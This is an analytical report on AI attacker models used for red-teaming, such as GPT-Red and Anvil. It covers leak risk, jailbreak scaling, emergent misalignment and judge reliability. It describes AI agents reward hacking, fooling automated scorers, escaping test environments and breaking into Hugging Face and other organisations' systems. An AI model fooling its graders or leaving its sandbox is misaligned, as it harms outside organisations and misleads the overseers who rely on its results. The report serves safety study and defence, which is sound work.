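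The simple formula can overestimate or underestimate the number of added successes. If available tools catch up steadily over the six months, the average advantage is half its starting value, and the expected number of added successes falls from six to three. But the chance of a leak and the added success may rise together, since a stronger attacker is more tempting to steal. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be strong, with a 9% chance of a leak and 35 percentage points of added success, or weak, with a 1% chance and 5 points. The averages are still 5% and 20 points, but the expected number of added successes is 9.6 instead of six.

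The formula also counts every success equally. Anvil has found jailbreaks that get answers about biological weapons, while GPT-Red's best-known successful attack was on a vending machine. One success of the first kind could do more harm than thousands of the second, so a developer would have to estimate different kinds of harm separately. For the worst kinds, even a very small chance of a leak could account for most of the total.

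### Who bears the risk

Some companies' models are much better protected against attacks than others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested several leading models for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether they searched randomly or with guidance from experts. Newer versions aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in every other area.

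It would be natural to conclude that a stolen attacker would do the most additional harm to the weakest models. But people can already jailbreak those models with the tools they have. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, available attackers got the most harmful answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, so even a perfect attacker could have added only ten points. The largest increase would come with models that resist ordinary attackers but have never faced a very strong one, as these invented figures illustrate:

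| Target | Available tools succeed | Stolen attacker succeeds | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly protected | 85% | 95% | 10 points |
| Moderately protected | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Trained against the stolen attacker | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

OpenAI's current models are closest to the last row, at least for direct injections. Other companies' models may be in the middle row. OpenAI designed GPT-Red to work on unfamiliar targets, and the class of attack it discovered works on a wide range of models. Its attacks don't always transfer, but a thief with the weights could use GPT-Red to develop new ones for each target.

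This gives OpenAI less reason to protect GPT-Red than society would want. OpenAI's products benefit from the training, while much of the harm from a leak would fall on competitors and their customers, who had no say in whether OpenAI built the attacker. OpenAI would still suffer some of the consequences, including lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But a developer that considered only its own products could reasonably spend less on security than the total risk justifies.

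Anvil can still get past Anthropic's newer classifiers. If someone obtained Anvil and an unprotected model capable of running it, Anthropic's products would be among the obvious targets, because Anvil's saved strategies were developed against them. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep Anvil secure.

Users have the least control over this. Someone whose agent follows an injected instruction may never find out, and can't easily compare how well different agents resist such attacks. Small companies that build agents on other developers' models have only slightly more control, since few could afford to train an attacker of their own. OpenAI disclosed the flaws that GPT-Red found in Vendy, and new safeguards for Vendy were being tested by July 2026. A company gets no such warning if GPT-Red has never attacked its agent.

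## Does skill at defeating safeguards carry over to other harms?

The estimate of what a leak would add counted only attacks on AI systems, but people often worry about attacker models for broader reasons. An attacker that beats one company's models might beat everybody's. It might also be good at breaking into ordinary software or manipulating people, and long practice at making other models misbehave might change how it behaves in general. People often treat these claims as one, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Researchers have tested hundreds of pairings of attackers and targets. There is much less evidence on hacking and persuasion, and the best-known experiments on changes in a model's general behaviour involved other kinds of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

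### New targets

The ability to write new attacks seems to carry over to unfamiliar models better than old attacks do. In OpenAI's test with nine models, old attacks worked on a new target only some of the time. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against three models and tested them on two. Mixtral-8x22B was used in training but not in the tests, so the attacker trained against it faced only models it had never attacked. The trained attackers consistently did better than the original Qwen3-8B, apparently including the one trained against Mixtral.

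An attacker's general ability also matters a lot. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, then instructed them to attack 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests, and a request counted as a success if any try worked. The researchers measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

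Attackers with higher exam scores did better, and targets with higher scores were harder to beat. The difference between the two scores predicted success well. If a is the attacker's score, t is the target's score and s is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds, then the typical relationship was

logit(s) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Putting some example scores into the formula gives these success rates:

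| Attacker's exam score | Target scores 60% | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| 90% | 91% | 65% | 31% |

A product can therefore become less safe without changing. If someone releases a much stronger open model, every older product faces a better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever that happens.

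The researchers also used the formula to forecast how well human testers would do, treating a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. They predicted that such a person would succeed on 31% of requests against a target with the same score, but on only about 11% against one that scores 95%. An exam score is a crude way to represent a human tester, though, because people can reuse a trick they discover on one request, whereas the attackers in the study started afresh each time.

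Anvil fits the general pattern, since 智东西 reports that it usually succeeded more often when it used a stronger Claude model. But if Anvil's attacker and its targets were about equally capable, the formula would predict success on only about a third of tasks, and Anvil succeeded in all 24 of the cybersecurity pairings that Anthropic compared with human experts. Anvil could make thousands of requests and check the classifiers' scores, while Panfilov's attackers had 25 tries and no access to such scores. So the formula is better at ranking attackers than at predicting the most a determined attacker could achieve.

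Safety training can also make a target's resistance to attacks differ greatly from the prediction. Four early versions of Meta's Llama resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores, possibly because some refused too readily and another had been trained to resist attacks. Later versions lost this advantage, which suggests that it came from Meta's training choices.

Training made GPT-Red a better attacker than an instructed GPT-5.5, the model it started from, though its exam scores presumably changed little. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their method might miss an improvement like this. They also cite evidence that attackers trained to beat one model often do poorly against newer ones. GPT-Red trained against many defenders, which should help it against newer models. Its low success rate against GPT-5.6 doesn't show whether it did, because GPT-5.6 had been trained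 on its attacks. A better test would use another company's new model that had not been trained on them.

The exam becomes less useful as models approach full marks. On the logit scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 67% to 80%. A few badly written questions could account for that one-point difference, so developers who want to predict attack skill in the strongest models will need a harder test.

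### Hacking software and persuading people

OpenAI's announcement reports no test of whether GPT-Red can break into ordinary software or persuade people, and 智东西's account of Anvil mentions no such test either. GPT-Red did get a coding agent to leak data, and Anvil got protected Claude models to exploit old bugs in Chrome. But Anthropic's rules required the target models to carry out every step of the hacking, so the Chrome result doesn't show that Anvil can hack software itself.

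Anvil's attacker could probably do some of the hacking itself, because it is a Claude model and directing a long technical task takes some understanding of the task. But Claude had that ability before anyone put it into Anvil. The decision to build an attacker model should depend on whether learning to attack AI systems makes a model better at hacking than it already was.

There are reasons to expect that GPT-Red's training made it slightly better at hacking. It practised in settings with files, tools and code repositories, where it had to plan, observe the results and try something else, as hackers do. However, OpenAI rewarded it for making another model fail, and the published description of that reward doesn't include finding flaws in programs. The skill GPT-Red practised most was writing text that a language model would wrongly obey, which doesn't help against a web server without a language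 model.

The case that this skill carries over to persuasion is a little stronger. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success was most closely related to its scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less closely to those in science and engineering. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness, and want developers to measure both. Hagendorff and colleagues found that the four attackers they studied used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85% of messages.

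Neither result shows that attack training makes a model more persuasive with people. The exam measures knowledge about psychology, not the ability to persuade, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them. Even if the relationship is real, it suggests that socially able models make good attackers, not that attack training makes models socially able. The flattery is even weaker evidence, because the attackers' instructions had suggested most of the techniques they used.

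People also differ from models in ways that would make much of the practice useless against them. A program can restart a conversation with a model thousands of times and keep whichever attempt works, but a person who has seen through one lie will be suspicious of the next. Some automated attacks are text that makes no sense to people. GPT-Red is reportedly poor at long exchanges even with other models, and winning a person over usually takes more than one message, so it would be surprising if it had become skilled at manipulating people.

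OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-Red and the model it started from the same hacking exercises and persuasion experiments with volunteers. Any difference would be due to the attack training. Testing GPT-Red alone would tell us much less, because a good score might come entirely from abilities it inherited from GPT-5.5. Until someone publishes such a comparison, we can only guess from how the training works, which makes a modest improvement in hacking and persuasion seem more likely than a large one.

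### Emergent misalignment

The claim about character rests on a different kind of experiment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others "emergent misalignment".

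Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the rate for that model at 20% of its answers, rising to 65% when the questions were worded like a coding task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much less evident in smaller ones, including one with 7 billion parameters. The small attackers in the open studies are therefore a poor guide to what might happen in GPT-Red.

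One possible explanation is that the model partly forgets its earlier safety training. Another is that it learns what sort of assistant it is supposed to be. An assistant that secretly gives its users dangerous code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would also give bad medical advice.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers train attackers. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account, the models then became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training removed this misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

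### What permission changes

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the requests gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, so the training examples did not imply that the assistant was malicious.

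Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking. When it told the model in the training instructions that hacking was acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, found that permission can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. They retested the model trained on insecure code for teaching, this time mentioning a class and legitimate purposes in their questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never under the ordinary wording. A control model trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. Attacker models may therefore be at risk of emergent misalignment even though their operators openly ask them to attack.

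The researchers call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing something poisonous. The model seemed normal when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The same thing happened with other attempted remedies. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the same kind of test questions:

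| Training | Model | Ordinary wording | Wording that resembles the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, unexplained | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Permission still helped a lot. GPT-4.1 also did worse than GPT-4o, which was trained on the same requests for teaching material and gave misaligned answers only about 0.3% of the time, even with the revealing wording. All these experiments used small amounts of supervised training, in which the model imitates written examples, so the percentages may not apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning.

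### Would it happen to an attacker model?

An attacker trained with permission is most like the model that wrote insecure code for a class. In the original experiment, the assistant acted against the person it was supposed to help. GPT-Red deceives other programs to meet a goal its operator set, so it can do its job without acting against the operator.

Developers train an attacker on its own attempts, which is also mildly reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when they approximated this kind of training. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that allowed false answers. They then tested it on other questions with the same instruction present. 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when it had learned from its own false answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. Including step-by-step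 reasoning in the training also reduced this misalignment. GPT-Red had both advantages, because it learned from its own attempts and began as a reasoning model.

However, OpenAI gave GPT-Red far more training than any model in these experiments received. In at least one of its self-play experiments, OpenAI also started the attacker from a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, so the attacker had fewer good behaviours to begin with.

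Whether the skill carries over to other harms may depend largely on what a model associates with the behaviour it is learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that permission works less well when a behaviour is strongly linked to bad character. It worked well for reward hacking, which resembles a student finding a loophole, and badly for answers that matched the biography of Hitler. Training data often describes red teaming as a respectable profession, so models may associate it only weakly with bad character. But the messages a red-teaming model writes are often manipulative, and reinforcement learning rewards the manipulation that works best.

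*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports an encouraging result from Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model learns both to attack and to defend. The model became safer overall, even when the researchers started with a version of Llama that had almost no safeguards left. Evidently, learning to attack doesn't have to make a model less safe. But this model was also learning to resist attacks, so we can't tell what effect learning to attack would have had alone. We would also expect a conditionally misaligned model to do well on standard safety tests, so the good results don't show that this one was sound.

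Conditional misalignment would be unusually hard to spot in an attacker model. The trigger for the model trained on fish recipes was a subject that rarely comes up, but an attacker's trigger would presumably be anything that resembles red teaming, which is all it does. Its operators expect it to write deceptive and hostile messages, so they could easily mistake real misalignment for good work. They would have to look for bad behaviour that the job does not call for, such as misleading the operators or interfering with the program that runs the test.

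### Two equally good attackers

To separate the danger of attack training from the danger of a capable model, suppose a developer has two attackers that succeed in the same 60 of 100 scenarios at the same cost. One was trained to attack, and the other is a general model instructed to do so. What could the trained attacker do that the instructed one could not?

Whether a thief planning other crimes should prefer a trained attacker or an equally successful instructed one depends on how the two came to be equal. If both had started from the same model and used the same tools, the trained one would probably be ahead, as GPT-Red was ahead of GPT-5.5. The instructed attacker could catch up by using a stronger model, and Panfilov's formula gives a rough estimate of how much stronger. If the trained attacker scores 70% on the exam, and training has raised its success against an equally capable target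 from 31% to 55%, an instructed attacker would need an exam score of about 81% to do as well against that target. The instructed attacker would then be the more capable model in general, and probably the better hacker and persuader, so the thief should prefer it.

The instructed attacker could also catch up by using better tools with the same underlying model. The two would then have similar general abilities and would differ mainly after someone removed the instructions. The instructed attacker would go back to being an ordinary assistant, while the trained one would keep its skill and whatever habits came with it. If the developer later gave the trained attacker an ordinary job, such as answering email that other companies' agents read, it might slip an attack into a reply without being asked.

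The trained attacker might also be harder to stop. In tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target after one success and asked nothing more, and Qwen3 sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. But Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail, so instructions alone can produce a persistent attacker. Training should make persistence more reliable, because an attacker gets no reward for giving up.

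This advantage shrinks if the developer has removed the general model's refusals, and the developer would have to remove most of them to make the two attackers equally good. With its safeguards on, Claude was of little use to Anvil. Two equally good attackers would therefore be about equally likely to help a criminal who got hold of them.

The remaining risk is that the trained attacker might misbehave without being told to. This mostly threatens the developer and its customers, and the developer can prevent much of it by giving the attacker no other work and not building products from its weights. Training a product on the attacker's output is less of a concern. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but OpenAI rewarded it for resisting them, so the training created no incentive to write them.

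To check, a developer could ask the trained attacker, its starting model and an instructed attacker the same harmless questions, some worded normally and some worded like a red-teaming task. If only the trained attacker gave malicious answers, and only to the questions worded like a red-teaming task, its training would be the likely cause. The developer could also ask each model to describe its failed attempts honestly, then compare the answers with the logs.

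## When the attacker cheats its own test

An attacker model can misbehave simply because misbehaving earns a good score, which is called reward hacking. It can do this in two main ways. It can fool the judge into counting failed attacks as successes, which gives the developer wrong numbers and a badly trained attacker. It can also leave the bounds of the test, for example by breaking into the system that holds the answers, and this can harm people who had nothing to do with the test. The company Hugging Face was harmed this way in July 2026, although the models responsible were not attacker models.

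### How a judge gets it wrong

Suppose the attacker is again trying to get a shop's confidential discount code, and the chatbot makes up a code that doesn't work. The shop has lost nothing, but a careless judge will count the attack as a success. Judges that check for harmful answers can make a similar mistake. According to *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a single automated judge tends to reward answers that open by agreeing to help, even when the rest is harmless or heavily hedged.

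Such mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 5% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge recognises all of them but also wrongly passes 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are true successes and 950 are failures, and the judge passes 95 of those failures. It reports 145 successes, of which about two thirds are false. If p is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that the judge passes, then

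false share of reported successes = f(1 − p) / [p + f(1 − p)]

The table applies the same judge, with f at 10%, to three targets.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 95% |

The judge's reports become less reliable as the target becomes safer. If a developer cut the true rate of successful attacks from 5% to 0.5%, a 90% reduction, the reported rate would fall by little more than a quarter. The developer might conclude that the new defence had mostly failed.

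In OpenAI's tests of direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's reported success rate was 0.05%, so the judge can't have wrongly counted more than 0.05% of the attempts as successes. It could still have missed real successes, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol look safer than it was.

### Training on the judge's mistakes

A false success does more damage in training, because the algorithm treats it as a real one and makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever fooled the judge.

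Suppose 900 of the same 1,000 attempts are serious attempts to get the real discount code, and the other 100 just ask the chatbot to invent one. The judge passes 60 of the invented codes. Among the serious attempts, it passes the 50 real successes and 35 failures. Requests for an invented code are therefore rewarded 60% of the time, and serious attempts only about 9%. The table shows what happens if training continues until 90% of attempts are requests for an invented code and nothing else changes.

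| Per 1,000 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 900 | 100 |
| Reported successes | 145 | 549 |
| True successes | 50 | 6 |

The reported success rate has almost quadrupled, while the true rate has fallen by nearly 90%. A developer who looked only at the reported rate would think training was going very well. Training the chatbot to resist these attacks would then teach it to refuse a harmless request and give it little practice at protecting the real code.

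Retrying until a judge passes something can have a similar effect without any training. In one method from the HackAgent study, the attacker could revise its request up to 12 times in each of eight parallel attempts, and it stopped once a scoring model marked a try as successful. The scorer therefore had up to 96 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passed 1% of failures and its mistakes were independent, 96 failed tries would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false success.

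This method's success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 would have been about 49% by the scorer's verdicts. A panel of other judges confirmed only 15.5% of the reported successes, which reduced the rate to 7.66%. Repeated search can't fully explain the drop, because the panel confirmed more than half of the successes from another method that also searched repeatedly.

### Real successes that reveal little

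A developer learns little even from genuine successes if the attacker keeps repeating one trick. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small attacker called Slingshot to talk another AI agent into using its tools for forbidden purposes, such as disclosing a customer's private records. Slingshot settled on a few short patterns rather than the elaborate persuasion they had expected, and separate training runs produced variants of the same approach.

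On 41 tasks held out from training, Slingshot succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. Given ten tries per task, it beat only 80.4% of the tasks, although ten tries would almost always be enough if each had an independent 67% chance of success. Slingshot usually beat a task almost immediately or kept failing at it, as we would expect of an attacker with few alternatives when its usual approach fails.

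The same weakness appeared when the researchers tried Slingshot on other companies' models. It succeeded in 56% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Training had made the attacker worse against GPT-5 Nano, since the untrained version had succeeded in 2.6% of attempts. A developer who tested GPT-5 Nano with Slingshot alone would have greatly overestimated its safety.

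### Outcomes that a program can check

Slingshot's successes were at least genuine, because a program checked whether the target had used the forbidden tool with the right details. An answer that only sounded compliant couldn't count, which makes the 67% more credible than a similar figure from a model judge.

A model judge still influenced the training. Successes were rare at first, so Nellessen and Kachman had a judge model score each attack for coherence and added that score to the reward. This helped, since the success rate on the held-back tasks was only 58.5% without it. But the attacker could also earn a reward for a failed attack if the judge scored it highly. The judge was the same model as the target, so text that confused one could well have confused the other.

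A forbidden tool call also doesn't prove that a safeguard failed. If the target would have made the call for anyone who asked clearly, the attacker has only learned to give clear instructions. The researchers therefore selected tasks that the target usually refused. For the final test, explicit refusals had to account for more than 80% of the untrained attacker's failures. They also left out any task that the untrained attacker had never completed, since it might have been impossible. Only 41 of the original 575 tasks qualified, so the success rate applies to a small, carefully chosen set.

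For many harms, a program has nothing suitable to check. It can detect that an agent sent a private file, but it can't determine whether instructions for making a weapon would work, and testing them would be too dangerous.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, considered model judges too unreliable under attack, so they counted an attack as successful if the target's answer closely resembled a reference answer and contained no words associated with refusal. The reference answers came from a model without safety training, but the researchers acknowledge that some may have been refusals anyway, which would inflate the success rate. A useless set of instructions can also closely resemble a useful one. The measure could also miss successful attacks, because the list of refusal words included "no", which might easily appear in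 a harmful answer.

### Panels of judges and human reviewers

When an attack's success has to be judged, a developer can use several judges. The HackAgent researchers used five models from five companies and counted an attack as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful. Suppose each judge wrongly counted 10% of failed attacks as successes, and the judges' mistakes were independent. Only about one failed attack in 2,200 would then get four or more votes. In the example with a true success rate of 5%, the false share of reported successes would fall from two thirds to under 1%.

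Real judges are unlikely to be independent, because models trained on similar material may make similar mistakes. They can also disagree about what counts as harmful. The panel confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 apparent successes it examined (47%). Four of the judges each labeled between 58% and 67% of the answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20% harmful. If *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* had required a unanimous vote, its success rates would have fallen by more than half.

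We can't tell from the votes alone whether Gemini was too strict or the other four judges were too lenient. We can be more confident in the comparisons between targets, since the same panel judged them all. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed at least 99% of what it reviewed, so its vote provided almost no information.

A panel that examines only reported successes can't find the ones the first scorer missed. It also takes more computation than a single judge, which is a serious disadvantage in training, where an attacker may make millions of attempts. HackAgent used one quick scorer to guide the attacks and brought in the panel afterwards. That works for measurement, but an attacker trained this way would still learn to exploit the quick scorer's weaknesses, and the panel would reveal the problem only later.

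Human reviewers can settle disagreements between models, but they are slow. At five minutes each, the 6,840 apparent successes would take 570 hours to check, and answers about biological weapons would need specialists. Checking a random sample would take much less time. If reviewers checked 100 reported successes and found 65 false, the share of false successes among all 6,840 would probably be between 56% and 74%. The reviewers should also sample the reported failures to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

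Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for training tasks on which a model could cheat. In some cases human reviewers mistakenly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on hacking ordinary software. The models went outside their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find information that would help them pass. They were general models, not ones trained to attack other AIs.

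OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary cause. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reaches a slightly different conclusion, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

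The agents had therefore gone outside the test to fool its judge. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found little evidence that they were also trying to deceive human reviewers. Their motive therefore looks narrow, but it was enough for about 700 agents to join an attack on another company.

METR's account of the motive depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Still, the behaviour of the agents under investigation fits METR's explanation, since they worked hard on ways to trick the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal research model was responsible for most of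 the rest.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to get involved.

Training may have made this worse. During one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common as the run went on. The company can't be sure how much training contributed to the incident, but the process is the same as in the discount-code example. The reward depended on the finished answer, so the algorithm reinforced whatever produced it, including copying.

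### The cost to OpenAI and the changes it made

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, but the incident led the company to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The incident also had legal consequences, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

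OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more training and evaluation. When it tested its monitoring system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. The new controls increase the computing power needed for parts of training by about 20%. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to this incident alone.

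OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. More of its graders will assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should discourage cheating, but a model could learn to exploit the new rewards by calling every difficult task broken. To prevent that, OpenAI would need enough tasks it knows are solvable, and would have to withhold the reward when a model wrongly gave up on one.

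### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. These were also general-purpose models doing hacking exercises without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the environment connected.

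Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. But after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on Claude's written reasoning as evidence of its beliefs.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is high for behaviour that could damage a stranger's systems. However, the newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

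The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the five other models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions can't explain all of the violations.

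OpenAI reports that its models exceeded the intended limits in tests by two outside partners, which may include the institute. The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Anthropic asks its outside testers to take similar precautions. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, for example by telling a model not to use the internet rather than saying it has no access. An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected.

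### Would an attacker model do the same?

None of these incidents shows that training a model to attack other AIs makes it more likely to leave a test. But developers often run attacker models under similar conditions, with reduced safeguards and a reward for persistence. Attackers' tasks may also come to resemble those in these incidents, because as targets improve, more of an attacker's goals will be nearly or completely impossible to achieve, like the 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's evaluation.

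In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. An attacker trained for a long time with a judge that was easy to fool might therefore learn to cheat more generally. However, the experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed tasks than a normal training run would, so it doesn't show how many flawed tasks it would take to cause this behaviour.

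The main difference is what the model can do during the test. In a hacking exercise, the model gets a computer and instructions to break into something, whereas many attacks on AI systems only require writing text and reading a reply. If GPT-Red controls only the body of one email, it has few ways to leave the test, even if leaving would help it. Anvil's attacker is closer to the models in the incidents because it is an agent with tools that can work on one task for thousands of messages. The lesson applies more strongly to attackers like Anvil's, and to any future version of GPT-Red that gets a computer.

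Containing the attacker is not always enough, because the target may have tools as well. An attacker that can only send messages could still cause harm outside the test if it took control of an agent connected to a real email account. The developer has to isolate the target, or limit it to accounts whose owners have agreed to the test. The judge and its records should be on a system that neither the attacker nor the target can reach.

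A developer can look for both kinds of cheating by including some goals known to be impossible. For example, the attacker might have to get a discount code from a chatbot that has never had one. Any reported success would mean that the judge made a mistake or the attacker broke the rules, and a reviewer could check each case to see which. Anthropic has added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its tests of new models. Impossible tasks also led many of OpenAI's agents to go out of bounds, so developers should run such tests only in a sealed environment, with monitoring that can stop the attacker immediately.

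## Who is allowed to use an attacker model

A sealed test environment protects outsiders from an attacker model that misbehaves, but not from a person who misuses one. To limit misuse, a developer has to decide who may run the attacker. Four arrangements exist at present. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself. Several companies offer offensive models to vetted users, though the best-documented ones attack ordinary software. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, develops its own automated attacks. Researchers also publish attack tools and methods that anyone can use.

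### Kept inside the developer

OpenAI describes its automated red-teamers as "internal-only", and it seems to have kept to that since GPT-Red. It used its "latest internal red-teaming attackers" to check the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* likewise describes the goal that led to Anvil as an "internal jailbreak-finding method".

One reason for this arrangement is that fewer people can misuse the attacker. It also lets the attacker use information that a developer would hesitate to give customers, such as the scores Anvil gets from Anthropic's classifiers. And the developer can fix a weakness before anyone outside learns about it.

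The drawback of keeping GPT-Red inside OpenAI is that most of the protection stays there too. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but other companies' models were not, even though some of those attacks work on them. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how good GPT-Red is and how thoroughly the company uses it before a launch.

OpenAI shared the benefit of GPT-Red without releasing it when it used the model to attack Vendy, the vending-machine agent, and reported the flaws. A developer could offer this as a regular service, in which a customer supplies a test copy of its agent and gets back a list of weaknesses. This would suit small companies that build agents on other people's models, but it would suit OpenAI's rivals much less, because they would be showing a competitor where their unreleased products fail.

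### Vetted users and the case of Daybreak Red

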